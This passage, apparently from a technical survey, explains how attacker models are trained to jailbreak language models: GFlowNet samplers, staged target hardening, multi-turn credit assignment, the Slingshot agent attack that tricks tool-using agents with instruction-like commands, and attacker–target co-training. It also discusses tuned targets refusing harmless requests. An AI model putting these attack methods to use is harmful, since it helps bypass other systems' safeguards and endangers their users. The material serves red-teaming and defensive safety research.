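2. Replace words specific to the goal with a placeholder, remove the labels that show which version wrote each attack, and shuffle the attacks. This keeps a change of subject from looking like a change of tactic.
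3. For each attack, mark the passage that seems to make it work and explain how in one sentence, without mentioning the subject. Some attacks will need two sentences because they combine tactics.
4. Delete the marked passage and send the rest to the target several times. If the attack works about as often as before, the passage was padding, and the explanation is probably wrong.
5. Have two people group the explanations independently. Two attacks belong together if the same repair would probably stop both. If the two sets of groups differ greatly, the number of tactics is uncertain.
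6. Make a table of goals against tactics, and report the number of tactics, the share of the most common one and the number found for each goal.

The table of goals against tactics shows gaps that totals can hide. If one attacker uses all five tactics on each of the 20 goals, and another uses each tactic on a different four goals, each tactic has a 20% share for both attackers. But the second attacker has shown only one way to reach each goal.

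Between readings, a program can track the share of attacks that use the most common four-word opening. In Tava's run against a frozen target, that share rose from 26% at update 1 to 66% at update 12. A rising share is a good reason to read a new sample, but a low share doesn't show that the attacks are varied, because attacks that use the same tactic can open with different words.

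## Sampling by reward and hardening the target in stages

Novelty and coverage bonuses add a term to an objective that otherwise favors the single best attack. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) instead train the attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so an attack with half the reward of another appears half as often rather than disappearing.

### The trajectory-balance loss

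A GFlowNet attacker usually learns by minimizing the trajectory-balance loss. For an attack x, this is

L(x) = ( log Z + log p(x) − log R(x) )²

Here p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and R(x) is the reward, which must be positive. The algorithm learns the number Z along with the attacker's weights. If the loss is zero for every possible attack, p(x) = R(x)/Z. The probabilities must add up to 1, so Z equals the sum of the rewards for all possible attacks.

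Suppose only three attacks exist, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, and Z is already correct at 10.

| Reward | Current probability | Desired probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 60% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 18% | 30% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 2.59 |

The neglected attack has the lowest reward but the largest loss. Training makes the first attack less probable and the other two more probable.

### Exploring, then smoothing

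Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, were the first to train a red-team attacker this way. Their reward is

R(x) = exp( (1/β) · E[ log h(y) ] ) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)

where h(y) is the judge's probability that reply y is toxic, and π₀ is the reference model. The expectation is an average over the target's replies, of which the team sampled five per attack. The constants β and γ, called temperatures, set how sharply the reward distinguishes between attacks. The team used β = 0.1 and γ = 1, so the first factor is the geometric mean of the judge's scores raised to the tenth power. If the reference model finds two attacks equally likely, one that always scores 0.9 should appear about 360 times as often as one that always scores 0.5. The logarithm also penalizes unreliable attacks. Four replies at 0.99 and one at 0.01 have an ordinary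 average of 0.79 but a geometric mean of only 0.39.

Training has two stages:

1. The attacker, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, first imitates 3,003 harmful prompts and then trains on the loss above for 5,000 steps. Each attack in a batch of 128 is either new or comes from a replay buffer, a store of earlier attacks with their rewards. The two sources are equally likely. The program also varies the sampling temperature for new attacks, so some are more random than the attacker's usual output.
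2. The program keeps every attack from the first stage with a judge's score above 0.7 and a log-likelihood above −100 under the reference model. It then discards the trained attacker and fine-tunes the starting model to imitate the kept attacks, all with equal weight.

The second stage, which the team calls smoothing, corrects a side effect of the reward. In one example from the paper, two grammatical attacks are almost equally effective, but their log-likelihoods under the reference model are −83 and −26. Sampling in proportion to the reward would produce the first about 10²⁵ times less often than the second. The second stage treats them alike because both pass the filter.

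Smoothing mattered most for targets with safety training. The table shows success rates for attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it and then tested on other models. REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm with no bonus for variety. The novelty bonus comes from the curiosity method.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-70b | Gemma-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
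| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 14.7% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE converged on practically one prompt, which worked on Gemma-2b-it and Mistral but on none of the other nine models tested. The two-stage attacker's prompts transferred to all ten. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat also succeeded against GPT-4o. All these targets are now several generations old.

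PPO's zero success rates are weak evidence against novelty bonuses. Prompting GPT-2 with five examples succeeded at least 18% of the time against the same target, so this PPO run did worse than no training and may have been badly tuned.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 attacks from each method. The two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded only 3.8% of the time against the copy tuned on two-stage attacks, compared with 81–92% against the other copies. That copy had trained on attacks from the same source, so the few-shot attacks are a fairer test. They succeeded 1.7% of the time against it, compared with 15–18% against most other copies. The paper's claim of robustness to other reinforcement learning methods is less informative, because REINFORCE's attacks failed against every tuned copy and PPO's had never worked. Scores on six general benchmarks changed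 by at most about one point, but these don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The judge also limits this method. When the team used a hate-speech classifier as the judge for Llama-2-7b-chat, the attacker learned to write prompts that drew polite refusals that the classifier rated toxic, with scores from 0.72 to 0.96 in the published examples. Llama Guard scored the same refusals near zero, so the team used it for all safety-trained targets.

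With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, the first stage took about 42 hours, compared with 103 for PPO and 127 for REINFORCE. Smoothing added two hours. A developer can reuse the stored attacks for a new target by rescoring them and repeating only the second stage. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) applied the method to other models and to attacks in Turkish.

### The objective or the stored attacks?

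With γ = 1, the distribution that GFlowNet training aims for, R(x)/Z, has the same form as the best attacker under the KL penalty, π₀(x) · exp( R/β ) / Z, except that it uses the average log score instead of the average score. PPO with a KL penalty would produce the same attacker if it used the average log score as its reward and reached its optimum. Sampling in proportion to the GFlowNet reward is less even than it sounds, because that reward already contains the exponential.

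The loss also makes little difference in on-policy training, where the attacker trains only on attacks it has just written. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) explains that half the squared loss then has the same average gradient as KL(p ‖ π*), where π* is the desired distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduces the same quantity, and *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) finds that the two methods differ only in how noisy their gradient estimates are.

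This divergence only weakly penalizes missing attacks. If π* gives half its probability to each of two families and the attacker writes attacks from only one, KL(p ‖ π*) is ln 2, or about 0.69, while the reverse divergence, KL(π* ‖ p), is infinite. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues on these grounds that FlowRL, a GFlowNet-style method for reasoning models, can still collapse.

The methods do differ when training uses stored attacks. Suppose an attack should have a probability of 1% and had it when it was stored, but the attacker now writes it only 0.01% of the time. To use the stored copy without bias, an on-policy method multiplies its effect by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is 0.01, so the attack has little effect on training. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) points out that trajectory balance needs no such weight. If Z is correct, its loss for this attack is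 (ln 100)², or about 21, and reducing that loss pushes the probability back up. A rare success can therefore keep influencing training long after the attacker has stopped writing it.

Storing attacks can also save time. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), several processors search for attacks and store them in a shared buffer while another trains the attacker. The paper reports that training ran at least four times faster on tasks that included red teaming. The trainer uses a mix of recent and high-reward attacks, because using only high-reward ones can itself cause collapse.

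In theory, the advantage of GFlowNet training over PPO should come mainly from off-policy training. Lee and colleagues' comparison can't confirm this, because their PPO and GFlowNet runs differed in the loss, the reward and the use of stored attacks.

A replay buffer doesn't guarantee variety either. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trained several attackers against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and grouped 1,024 attacks from each by similarity. The standard GFlowNet succeeded 94% of the time but produced only about 18 distinct successful attacks, compared with 3 for PPO. They blame errors in the learned Z, and their alternative compares two attacks at a time:

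( log( p(x₁)/p(x₂) ) − log( R(x₁)/R(x₂) ) )²

Z cancels out, and the best attacker stays the same. They also replaced the reference model's probability in the reward with a minimum standard of fluency. The table gives the number of distinct successful attacks for each combination.

| Reward | Learned Z | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score only | 0 | 0 |
| Score × reference probability | 14 | 20 |
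| Score, with a minimum total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Score, with a minimum for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Changing the reward made a larger difference than changing the loss. Without any fluency term, the attackers got high scores from the judge with gibberish, but multiplying the reward by a text's probability under the reference model limited them to texts that model was already likely to produce. The full method, which also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, found 134 distinct attacks. A developer using a GFlowNet should therefore try a fluency threshold before trying a new loss.

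### Removing the reward for known attacks

Better sampling doesn't help much if easy attacks keep earning high rewards. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, observed that GFlowNet attackers still concentrated on easy kinds of harm, and they changed the target to prevent this. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the attacker against the current target for 1,000 steps, and add every attack that scores above a threshold to a permanent collection.
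2. Instruct the target to write refusals to the collected attacks, and fine-tune it on them.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty the replay buffer, whose stored rewards no longer apply.
4. Repeat until the attacker has trained for 5,000 steps, with four rounds of tuning in between. Then train a final attacker to imitate the whole collection.

The final version of the target trains on attacks from all rounds, so the latest ones don't dominate its training data. This method keeps the target fixed while the attacker searches, whereas co-training updates both models throughout a run.

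Tuning the target shifts the attacker toward other kinds of attack. For example, suppose the reference model writes fictional scenarios 9% of the time and reformatting requests 1% of the time, and no other kind of attack works. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, each kind's share of the attacker's prompts is proportional to its reference probability times the tenth power of its score.

| Target | Score of fiction | Score of reformatting | Share of fiction | Share of reformatting |
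|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Tuned on fiction, narrow effect | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| Tuned on fiction, broad effect | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |

The shares are for a perfectly trained attacker. A real attacker that had almost stopped writing reformatting requests might write them 0.1% of the time, so only 6% of batches of 64 new attacks would contain at least one. Resetting the attacker returns the rate to 1%, so 47% of batches would contain at least one.

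The last row shows a drawback. The attacker moves to reformatting requests, which score 0.8 on the original target, but the program would save none of them with a collection threshold of 0.7.

Tuning the target serves a similar purpose to a novelty bonus, but it lowers the reward for any attack the tuning stops, even if the text looks new. Padding an old attack therefore earns no reward unless the padded version gets past the tuned target.

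### How well the hardened targets resisted

Yun and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker against four small open-weight targets, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge and three runs per target. They tuned one copy of each target on attacks from the two-stage GFlowNet and another on attacks from Active Attacks, then tested each copy on the other method's attacks. The ± figures show the spread between runs.

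| Target | Active Attacks against GFlowNet-tuned copy | GFlowNet against Active Attacks-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.3% ± 25.5 | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8% ± 7.2 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.2% ± 37.0 | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.3% ± 19.4 | 0.26% |
| Average | 28.1% | 0.24% |

The first row compares success rates for different attackers on different copies of the target, although the abstract describes it as an improvement "from 0.07% to 31.28%" and a gain of more than 400 times. The ratio is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. The direction of the result is convincing, since it holds on average for all four targets, but its size is uncertain.

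Attacks generated by other methods give a fairer comparison of GFlowNet and Active Attacks. Averaged over the four targets, attacks from PPO with a novelty bonus succeeded 16.4% of the time against the copies tuned with GFlowNet and 0.7% of the time against those tuned with Active Attacks. For REINFORCE, the rates were 6.6% and 0%. The paper's headline defense rates, 91.0% and 99.7%, are averages over six sets of attacks, two of which failed about 98% of the time even against untuned targets.

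A better GFlowNet can produce a similar gap without staged tuning. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments on the same Qwen model, their attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time against a copy tuned on standard GFlowNet attacks, while standard GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.03% of the time against a copy tuned on theirs. They used a different judge and did not compare their method with Active Attacks.

Staged tuning broadened the kinds of harm the attacks covered. The six published GFlowNet attacks on the Qwen model all ask how to find out where somebody lives, while the six from Active Attacks fall under six of the judge's 11 categories. Variety across categories increased with each round until it leveled off after five. The attacks varied more in goals than in tactics, as the limit of 20 tokens left little room for anything elaborate, and most of the published ones are short, direct requests.

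Some of these successes also look like errors by the judge. In one, the prompt asked how doctors treat tetanus, and the target gave ordinary medical information. Tuning then teaches the target to refuse such questions. General benchmark scores barely changed, but Yun and colleagues don't report testing whether the target refuses harmless requests. That test is essential when the tuning data consists only of refusals.

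The paper also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from tuning the target, because it reports no run that resets the attacker but leaves the target unchanged. Tava's repeated runs favored the same attack family, so resetting the attacker would probably achieve less on its own.

### What staged hardening costs

Tuning the Qwen target added 1 hour 18 minutes (5.8%) to the 22 hours 34 minutes of attacker training and did not change the number of queries. A larger target would take more computation to tune, and a developer would have to run a modified copy of it during the search.

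The method also requires permission to train the target, which rules out most outsiders testing a commercial model. They can instead run the search on a small open-weight model and use the collected attacks elsewhere. Yun and colleagues tuned nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on attacks found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The tuned models resisted 97–99% of a pool of attacks from all the methods. But this still requires tuning the larger model, and it can miss weaknesses that the small model doesn't share.

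Attacks from later rounds succeeded against a tuned model, and some may exploit weaknesses that the tuning created and the original model lacks. Against the four untuned targets, the final Active Attacks attacker succeeded 88.8% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the GFlowNet attacker. Attacks that work only on tuned copies could explain part of this difference, though harder attacks may also be less reliable. A developer who wants to report failures of the original model should rerun every collected attack on it, including those that narrowly missed the threshold in later rounds.

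The attacks in these comparisons came from attackers that had finished training before the final tuning, so the 99.7% defense rate doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker trained on it afterwards. The method relies on a new attacker finding new weaknesses after each round of tuning. A developer who wants a hardened model therefore needs another test, and the natural one is to train a new attacker against the final model and count its successful attacks.

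## Attacks that take several turns

A target that refuses a harmful request in a single message may still comply after a few exchanges. The attacker can open with something harmless and base its next message on the reply. The training algorithms stay the same, but the developer has to decide how to divide the reward among several messages.

### The conversation as the unit of attack

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, treat a conversation as a sequence of states. Before turn t, the state is

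s_t = (g, x₁, y₁, …, x_{t−1}, y_{t−1})

where g is the goal, each x is a message from the attacker and each y is a reply from the target. The attacker's move is the whole next message, and the target's reply completes the next state. The target is therefore part of the environment, and training changes only the probabilities of the attacker's own tokens. The attacker tries to maximize the expected sum of the rewards r₁ to r_T, though all of them except the last may be zero.

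Attackers can use several messages in ways other than a back-and-forth conversation. GPT-Red practices on the target privately before its final attack, and the attacker in *SEMA* (2026) writes all its messages before the conversation starts.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker knows before its last message | What the target sees along with that message |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The replies so far | All earlier messages and replies |
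| Conversation planned in advance | No replies | All earlier messages and replies |
| Independent attempts | No replies | Nothing else |
| Practice queries, then one attack | The replies to its practice queries | Nothing else |

The difference between starting a new attempt and continuing a conversation matters most after a refusal, because a continued conversation keeps the refusal in the target's context. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

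Reported success rates often allow the attacker several attempts as well as several turns. Park and colleagues' main measure, for example, allows three conversations of up to five turns each, so the attacker can send up to 15 messages per goal.

### Dividing the reward among the turns

Suppose an attack succeeds at turn five. The table gives the judge's score for each reply and the reward for each message under three other schemes.

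| Turn | What happens | Judge's score | Shared reward | Change in score | Sum of this and later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless opening, answered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | Digression, answered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Related request, partly answered | 0.4 | 1 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Direct request, refused | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Follow-up to turn 3, fully answered | 1 | 1 | +1.0 | 1.0 |

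GRPO also subtracts the average reward of other conversations on the same goal, so a message with a reward of 0 may become less likely.

A shared reward strengthens all five messages equally, including the digression and the refused request. To test how common such useless messages are, He and colleagues took successful conversations, deleted one earlier exchange at a time and had the target answer the final message again. The attack still worked in 52.9% of cases. The error averages out over many conversations because useless messages also occur in failed attacks, but the attacker needs more conversations to learn.

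The other 47.1% probably overstates how many messages mattered. If the target complies with the full conversation 70% of the time, deleting an irrelevant exchange will still seem to stop the attack in 30% of tests. The test can also miss messages that matter, because when two exchanges have the same effect, the attack still works if only one is deleted.

Rewarding each message with the judge's score for that turn reinforces the messages at turns 3 and 5 but gives the opening no reward, even if the attack depended on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each turn separately and compare the scores of all turns on the same goal. The opening scores below the example's average of 0.28, so training on this conversation alone would make it less likely. They also score how well the attacker's messages build on each other, which can offset this effect.

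The change in score correctly penalizes the refused request. It also has a useful total:

Σ (s_t − s_{t−1}) = s_T − s₀

where s_t is the judge's score at turn t and s₀ is the starting score, here 0. The attacker therefore gains nothing overall by losing ground and winning it back. But the message at turn 5 gets +1.0, of which 0.4 only recovers what turn 4 lost, and the opening still gets nothing. Differences are also noisier than scores. If the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in each change has a standard deviation of 0.14.

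Park and colleagues credit each message with its own score and all later ones. If R_t is this sum, the advantage of the message at turn t is

A_t = (R_t − mean of R_t) / (standard deviation of R_t)

with both statistics taken over ten conversations on the same goal at the same turn. An opening can thus earn credit for what it makes possible, and a late message gets none for scores that came before it. A second version normalizes the current score and the sum of later scores separately, then adds them. The two versions performed almost equally well. In the example, both still credit the digression with everything that followed, and only comparison with other conversations can correct this.

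He and colleagues use their deletion test to assign credit. Suppose deleting turns 1 to 4, one at a time, lowers the final score by 0.8, 0, 0.7 and 0. Their method normalizes these differences and converts them into multipliers for the shared advantage. With its strength setting at 0.5, the multipliers are about 1.50, 0.62, 1.26 and 0.62, and the final message keeps a multiplier of 1. Of these schemes, only this one gives the opening more credit than the digression.

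He and colleagues use another rule for failed conversations, because deleting an exchange rarely turns a failure into a success. They look at how harmful the attacker's messages usually are at each point in successful conversations, and put more of the blame on messages that don't fit, such as those that ask for too much too early or are still harmless near the end. They also blame messages that stray from the goal, and add a separate penalty for each refusal.

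### Drift, lost goals and cost

Adding up turn scores can reward an attacker that never succeeds. A conversation with scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 totals 2.1, while the successful one above totals only 1.4. The attacker could learn to keep the target talking vaguely about a forbidden subject. The total change in score ranks the two conversations correctly, at 0.5 and 1.0, and so does a shared reward for success.

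Summed scores also favor early success. Park and colleagues ran every training conversation for five turns, so an attack that succeeds at once and keeps drawing harmful replies earns about 5, while one that succeeds only at the end earns 1. In successful conversations, their attacker first succeeded at turn 1.67 on average, compared with turn 3.06 for *SEMA*, which rewards only the last reply. Against Qwen2.5-7B, their attacker's average was 1.26, so at least 74% of its successful conversations needed only the first message.

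A conversation can also drift from the original request and end in a harmful reply about something else. *SEMA* tries to prevent this by having a model rate the last reply on harm, detail and how well it matches that request. DialTree, the method in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, uses a classifier to drop conversations that leave the topic. Without this check, its success rate fell by an average of 6.8 percentage points across three targets.

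Longer conversations also give the attacker more chances to break the output format. If 10% of messages are malformed, only 59% of five-turn conversations are free of format errors. DialTree's attacker learned the format in its warm start but stopped following it during reinforcement learning, probably because the updates for failed conversations made every token in them less likely, including the format markers. Within 40 training steps, nearly all conversations were malformed and the reward fell to almost zero. Leaving the markers out of the updates for failed conversations kept the malformed share below 50% for most of the run.

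The number of calls to the target grows with the number of turns. Park and colleagues' ten five-turn conversations per goal require 50 replies and 50 verdicts, five times as many as ten single messages. The deletion test adds up to four replies for each five-turn success. The target also has to process the earlier text again at every turn, unless the software stores the intermediate results. If all exchanges are equally long, the target processes 15 exchanges' worth of text in a five-turn conversation, compared with five in five independent attempts. Ending a conversation at its first success reduces both the number of calls and the amount of text processed.

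### Slingshot

Slingshot has no tools of its own, so it depends on those of the agent it talks to. Nellessen and Kachman call this a tag-along attack. It differs from prompt injection because the files and emails in the test environment contain no planted text, and Slingshot is identified to the target as an outsider.

The environment is AgentDojo, with its workspace, banking, travel and Slack tasks. After each message, a program checks whether the forbidden action or leak has happened. The conversation ends when the attack succeeds, the turns run out or the target uses a tool for ending suspicious conversations. Slingshot receives the target's replies and shortened tool outputs.

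Nellessen and Kachman wrote a set of scenarios by hand and varied names, data and phrasing to get 575 tasks. They ran an untrained attacker 100 times on each task and used the results to choose two groups:

- 70 training tasks, on which it succeeded 6–20% of the time and more than half of its failures involved a refusal.
- 41 test tasks, on which it succeeded at most 6% of the time, but at least once, and more than 80% of its failures involved a refusal.

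Slingshot trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without a warm start, to attack Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In half the conversations, the target had instructions to be vigilant about security. The other half left them out so that the attacker had easier successes to learn from. Nellessen and Kachman chose CISPO, a relative of GRPO, as the training algorithm because it learns better from improbable tokens that turn out to be useful. Each step used 256 conversations, each with up to three attacker messages of at most 64 tokens. The run took 460 steps, or about 118,000 conversations, and 39 hours on four A100 GPUs.

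On the test tasks, Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the untrained model given instructions on how to attack. Refusals fell from 66.8% to 10.0%. The baseline is low partly because the tasks chosen were ones on which an untrained attacker had almost always failed. Some test tasks may also closely resemble training tasks, since both came from the same scenarios.

Slingshot's successes were concentrated on certain tasks, which it usually solved at once, while it hardly ever solved the others. If every task had a 67% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would almost always be enough, but ten attempts solved only 80.4% of tasks.

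Nellessen and Kachman had expected the attacker to learn persuasion. Instead it learned to write short commands that resemble system instructions, and a version limited to one message did nearly as well. Its highest success rate during training was 73.1%, compared with 77.4% for the version with three messages. The single-message version could write 1,024 tokens but used only about 70. Even the 67.0% result comes from a test with one message per attempt. (The earlier comparison without the coherence score is also less clean than it looks, because that attacker had trained on single messages and the main one on conversations.)

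This is good evidence that these tasks don't require a conversation. It is weaker evidence about persuasion in general, because 64 tokens per message leave little room to persuade and a command can be enough to trigger a tool call.

The table shows how Slingshot performed against other targets without further training. The two middle columns are for the untrained attacker.

| Target | Goal only | With attack instructions | Slingshot |
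|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The gains on other models are much smaller than on the training target. Gemini already did what the untrained attacker wanted in 40.7% of attempts, so training added only about 15 points. GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku refused Slingshot at least 99% of the time, more often than they refused the untrained attacker. Slingshot's commands apparently work on some models but make the attack easier for others to recognize.

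Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to resist prompt injection. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that this training weakened its other defenses, but the model also complied far more often with the untrained attacker, so it may be more likely to follow instructions in general. The researchers tested it without the separate input channel that its defense relies on for untrusted text.

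### Other attackers trained on conversations

DialTree gives one reward per conversation but compares individual messages by branching. At each turn, the attacker writes several alternative messages, and each one continues as a separate conversation. Suppose it tries two openings and continues each in four ways, with three successes after opening A and one after opening B. Subtracting the average reward (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (also 0.5) gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Opening A's advantages add up to +2 and opening B's to −2. Without branching, each opening would have only one outcome, which might be due to luck.

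Four branches at every turn would require 1,364 messages per goal over five turns, so the program keeps only a random selection. In an ablation, branching raised the success rate by an average of 9.8 points compared with separate conversations.

DialTree's attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained only against the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In testing, it had one conversation of up to five turns to achieve each goal. Its success rate averaged 81.5% across 12 other models and was 71% against one of them, Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-4o, which was not used to compute the training reward, judged the replies. All the targets date from 2025 or earlier.

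Experiments with other credit schemes suggest that a shared reward already provides much of the benefit. In *TROJail* (2025), training on the final outcome alone gave an average success rate of 81.4%. Adding turn rewards learned from the outcomes raised it to 83.7%, and hand-designed turn rewards raised it to 86.2%. He and colleagues found a larger effect with a 3-billion-parameter attacker that had one conversation per goal:

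| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| GRPO with a shared reward | 72.4% |
| With the deletion test for successes | 77.5% |
| And the rule for failures | 81.6% |
| And the penalty for refusals | 85.0% |

The same classifier determined both the reward and these success rates, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting its errors. He and colleagues report that their method also outperformed the competing methods under two other judges.

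Park and colleagues report the highest rates, 98.3% and 97.9% for their two versions, compared with 86.6% for *SEMA* and 86.2% for *TROJail*. But they used a newer and larger attacker for their own method than for their reproduction of *SEMA*, and they copied *TROJail*'s results from its paper, so the gap can't be attributed to credit assignment alone. When they counted only the last reply of a single conversation, their attacker and *SEMA* did about equally well on the training target (71.4% and 71.1%), but theirs did better on the other models.

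After training against Llama-3.1-8B, this attacker succeeded against gpt-oss-20b, a resistant target, in at most 3.6% of conversations, judged by the last reply. Training directly against gpt-oss-20b gave success rates between 88% and 96%, but under a more lenient measure that allowed three conversations per goal and counted success at any turn.

DialTree provides the clearest test of conversation length. Its success rate rose on all three targets as the limit went from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. DialTree attributes the drop to a single final reward giving too little guidance over seven turns. But an attacker with five turns also gets five chances to draw a harmful reply. DialTree's first messages succeeded 26.1% of the time, and five independent attempts at that rate would succeed on about 78% of goals, close to the 81.5% for full conversations. Attempts at the same goal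 aren't really independent, so the figure would be lower. A fair test would train an attacker on single messages and give it five attempts at each goal.

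## Training the attacker and the target together

Most of the attackers described so far trained against a fixed target, and staged hardening changes the target only between rounds. Co-training, also called self-play, updates both models in the same run. When the target learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning a reward. The attacker then has to find another, which becomes training material for the target.

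### Why the target needs a second reward

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* starts from a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses:

min over the attacker, max over the target:  E[ r(x, y) ]

Here r(x, y) rates the target's reply y to attack x from −1 to 1. Harmful replies get a negative rating, and a plain refusal gets 0. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its behavior alone. At that point no attack draws a harmful reply, for the following reason:

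1. The target can always get 0 by refusing, so its average rating at the equilibrium can't be below 0.
2. If some attack drew a negative rating, the attacker could write only that attack and push the average below 0.
3. This contradicts the first step, so no such attack exists.

The guarantee assumes an exact equilibrium, which real training doesn't reach, and it defines "harmful" as whatever the judge rates below 0. Even a target that refuses every request would meet the guarantee, since the judge would rate all its replies 0.

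Self-RedTeam, the system in that paper, therefore adds a second reward, which the target earns for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Half of the system's attacks start from harmless requests. The table shows the target's total if each reward is worth one point.

| Request | Reply | Harmless reply | Correct choice to refuse or answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
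| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

When harmful and harmless requests are equally common, a target that refuses everything averages 1 point, and one that refuses only the harmful requests averages 2. Without the reward for answering harmless requests, both would average 1, so training would not favor answering anything.

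The attacker's reward is the negative of the target's total reward, so the attacker also gains when the target refuses a harmless request.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and target. In each role, the model reasons before it writes, and this reasoning is hidden from the other role. The classifier WildGuard judges whether the attack is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Because the two roles train the same weights toward opposing goals, the algorithm normalizes advantages separately for each role.

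The most useful comparison is with a target trained on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-14B on three sets of existing jailbreaks.

| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play helped on two of the three. It also lowered the success rate of PAIR, which adapts its attacks to the target, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. This weakness isn't surprising, because Self-RedTeam trained on single messages.

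Training for both versions also included ordinary questions with answers from the original model. Without these examples, self-play made the model more resistant, with a WildJailbreak rate of 27.2%, but the share of comparisons it won against GPT-4o in a test of general conversation fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the examples, that share was 38.1%. Developers should therefore track conversation quality as well as refusals, because a model that answers every harmless request can still give poor answers.

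### Two models with different aims

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) give the attacker and the target separate weights. They argue that a model can't be a safe target if it will write harmful attacks when prompted. Self-RedTeam's shared model did become more resistant to attacks, but separate models let a developer keep the attacking skill out of the released product.

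Their system, AdvGame, also drops the zero-sum rule. With their judge, a zero-sum attacker could win by making the target produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. AdvGame instead swaps the two aims:

| Request | Target's aim | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Decline and offer safe, related information | Get the target to comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Get the target to decline |

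Neither side gains from gibberish. The aim for harmful requests also differs from Self-RedTeam's, which gives a safe answer less than a refusal.

AdvGame's judge picks the better of two outputs, because Paulus and colleagues expect language models to be better at comparing than at scoring. For each request, the attacker writes two attacks, and the target writes two replies to each. The judge first picks the better reply to each attack, then compares the attacks by those better replies. It always prefers an attack that keeps the meaning of the original request to one that changes it.

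Each model then learns from its pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). If w is the winning text, l the losing text, π the model and π₀ its reference, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(w)/π₀(w) ) − log( π(l)/π₀(l) ) ] ),  with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the bracket becomes ln 4 and, with AdvGame's β of 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. This method also works on text from a slightly different version of the model, which lets AdvGame generate its training text with a moving average of each model's recent weights. The averaging smooths out sudden changes.

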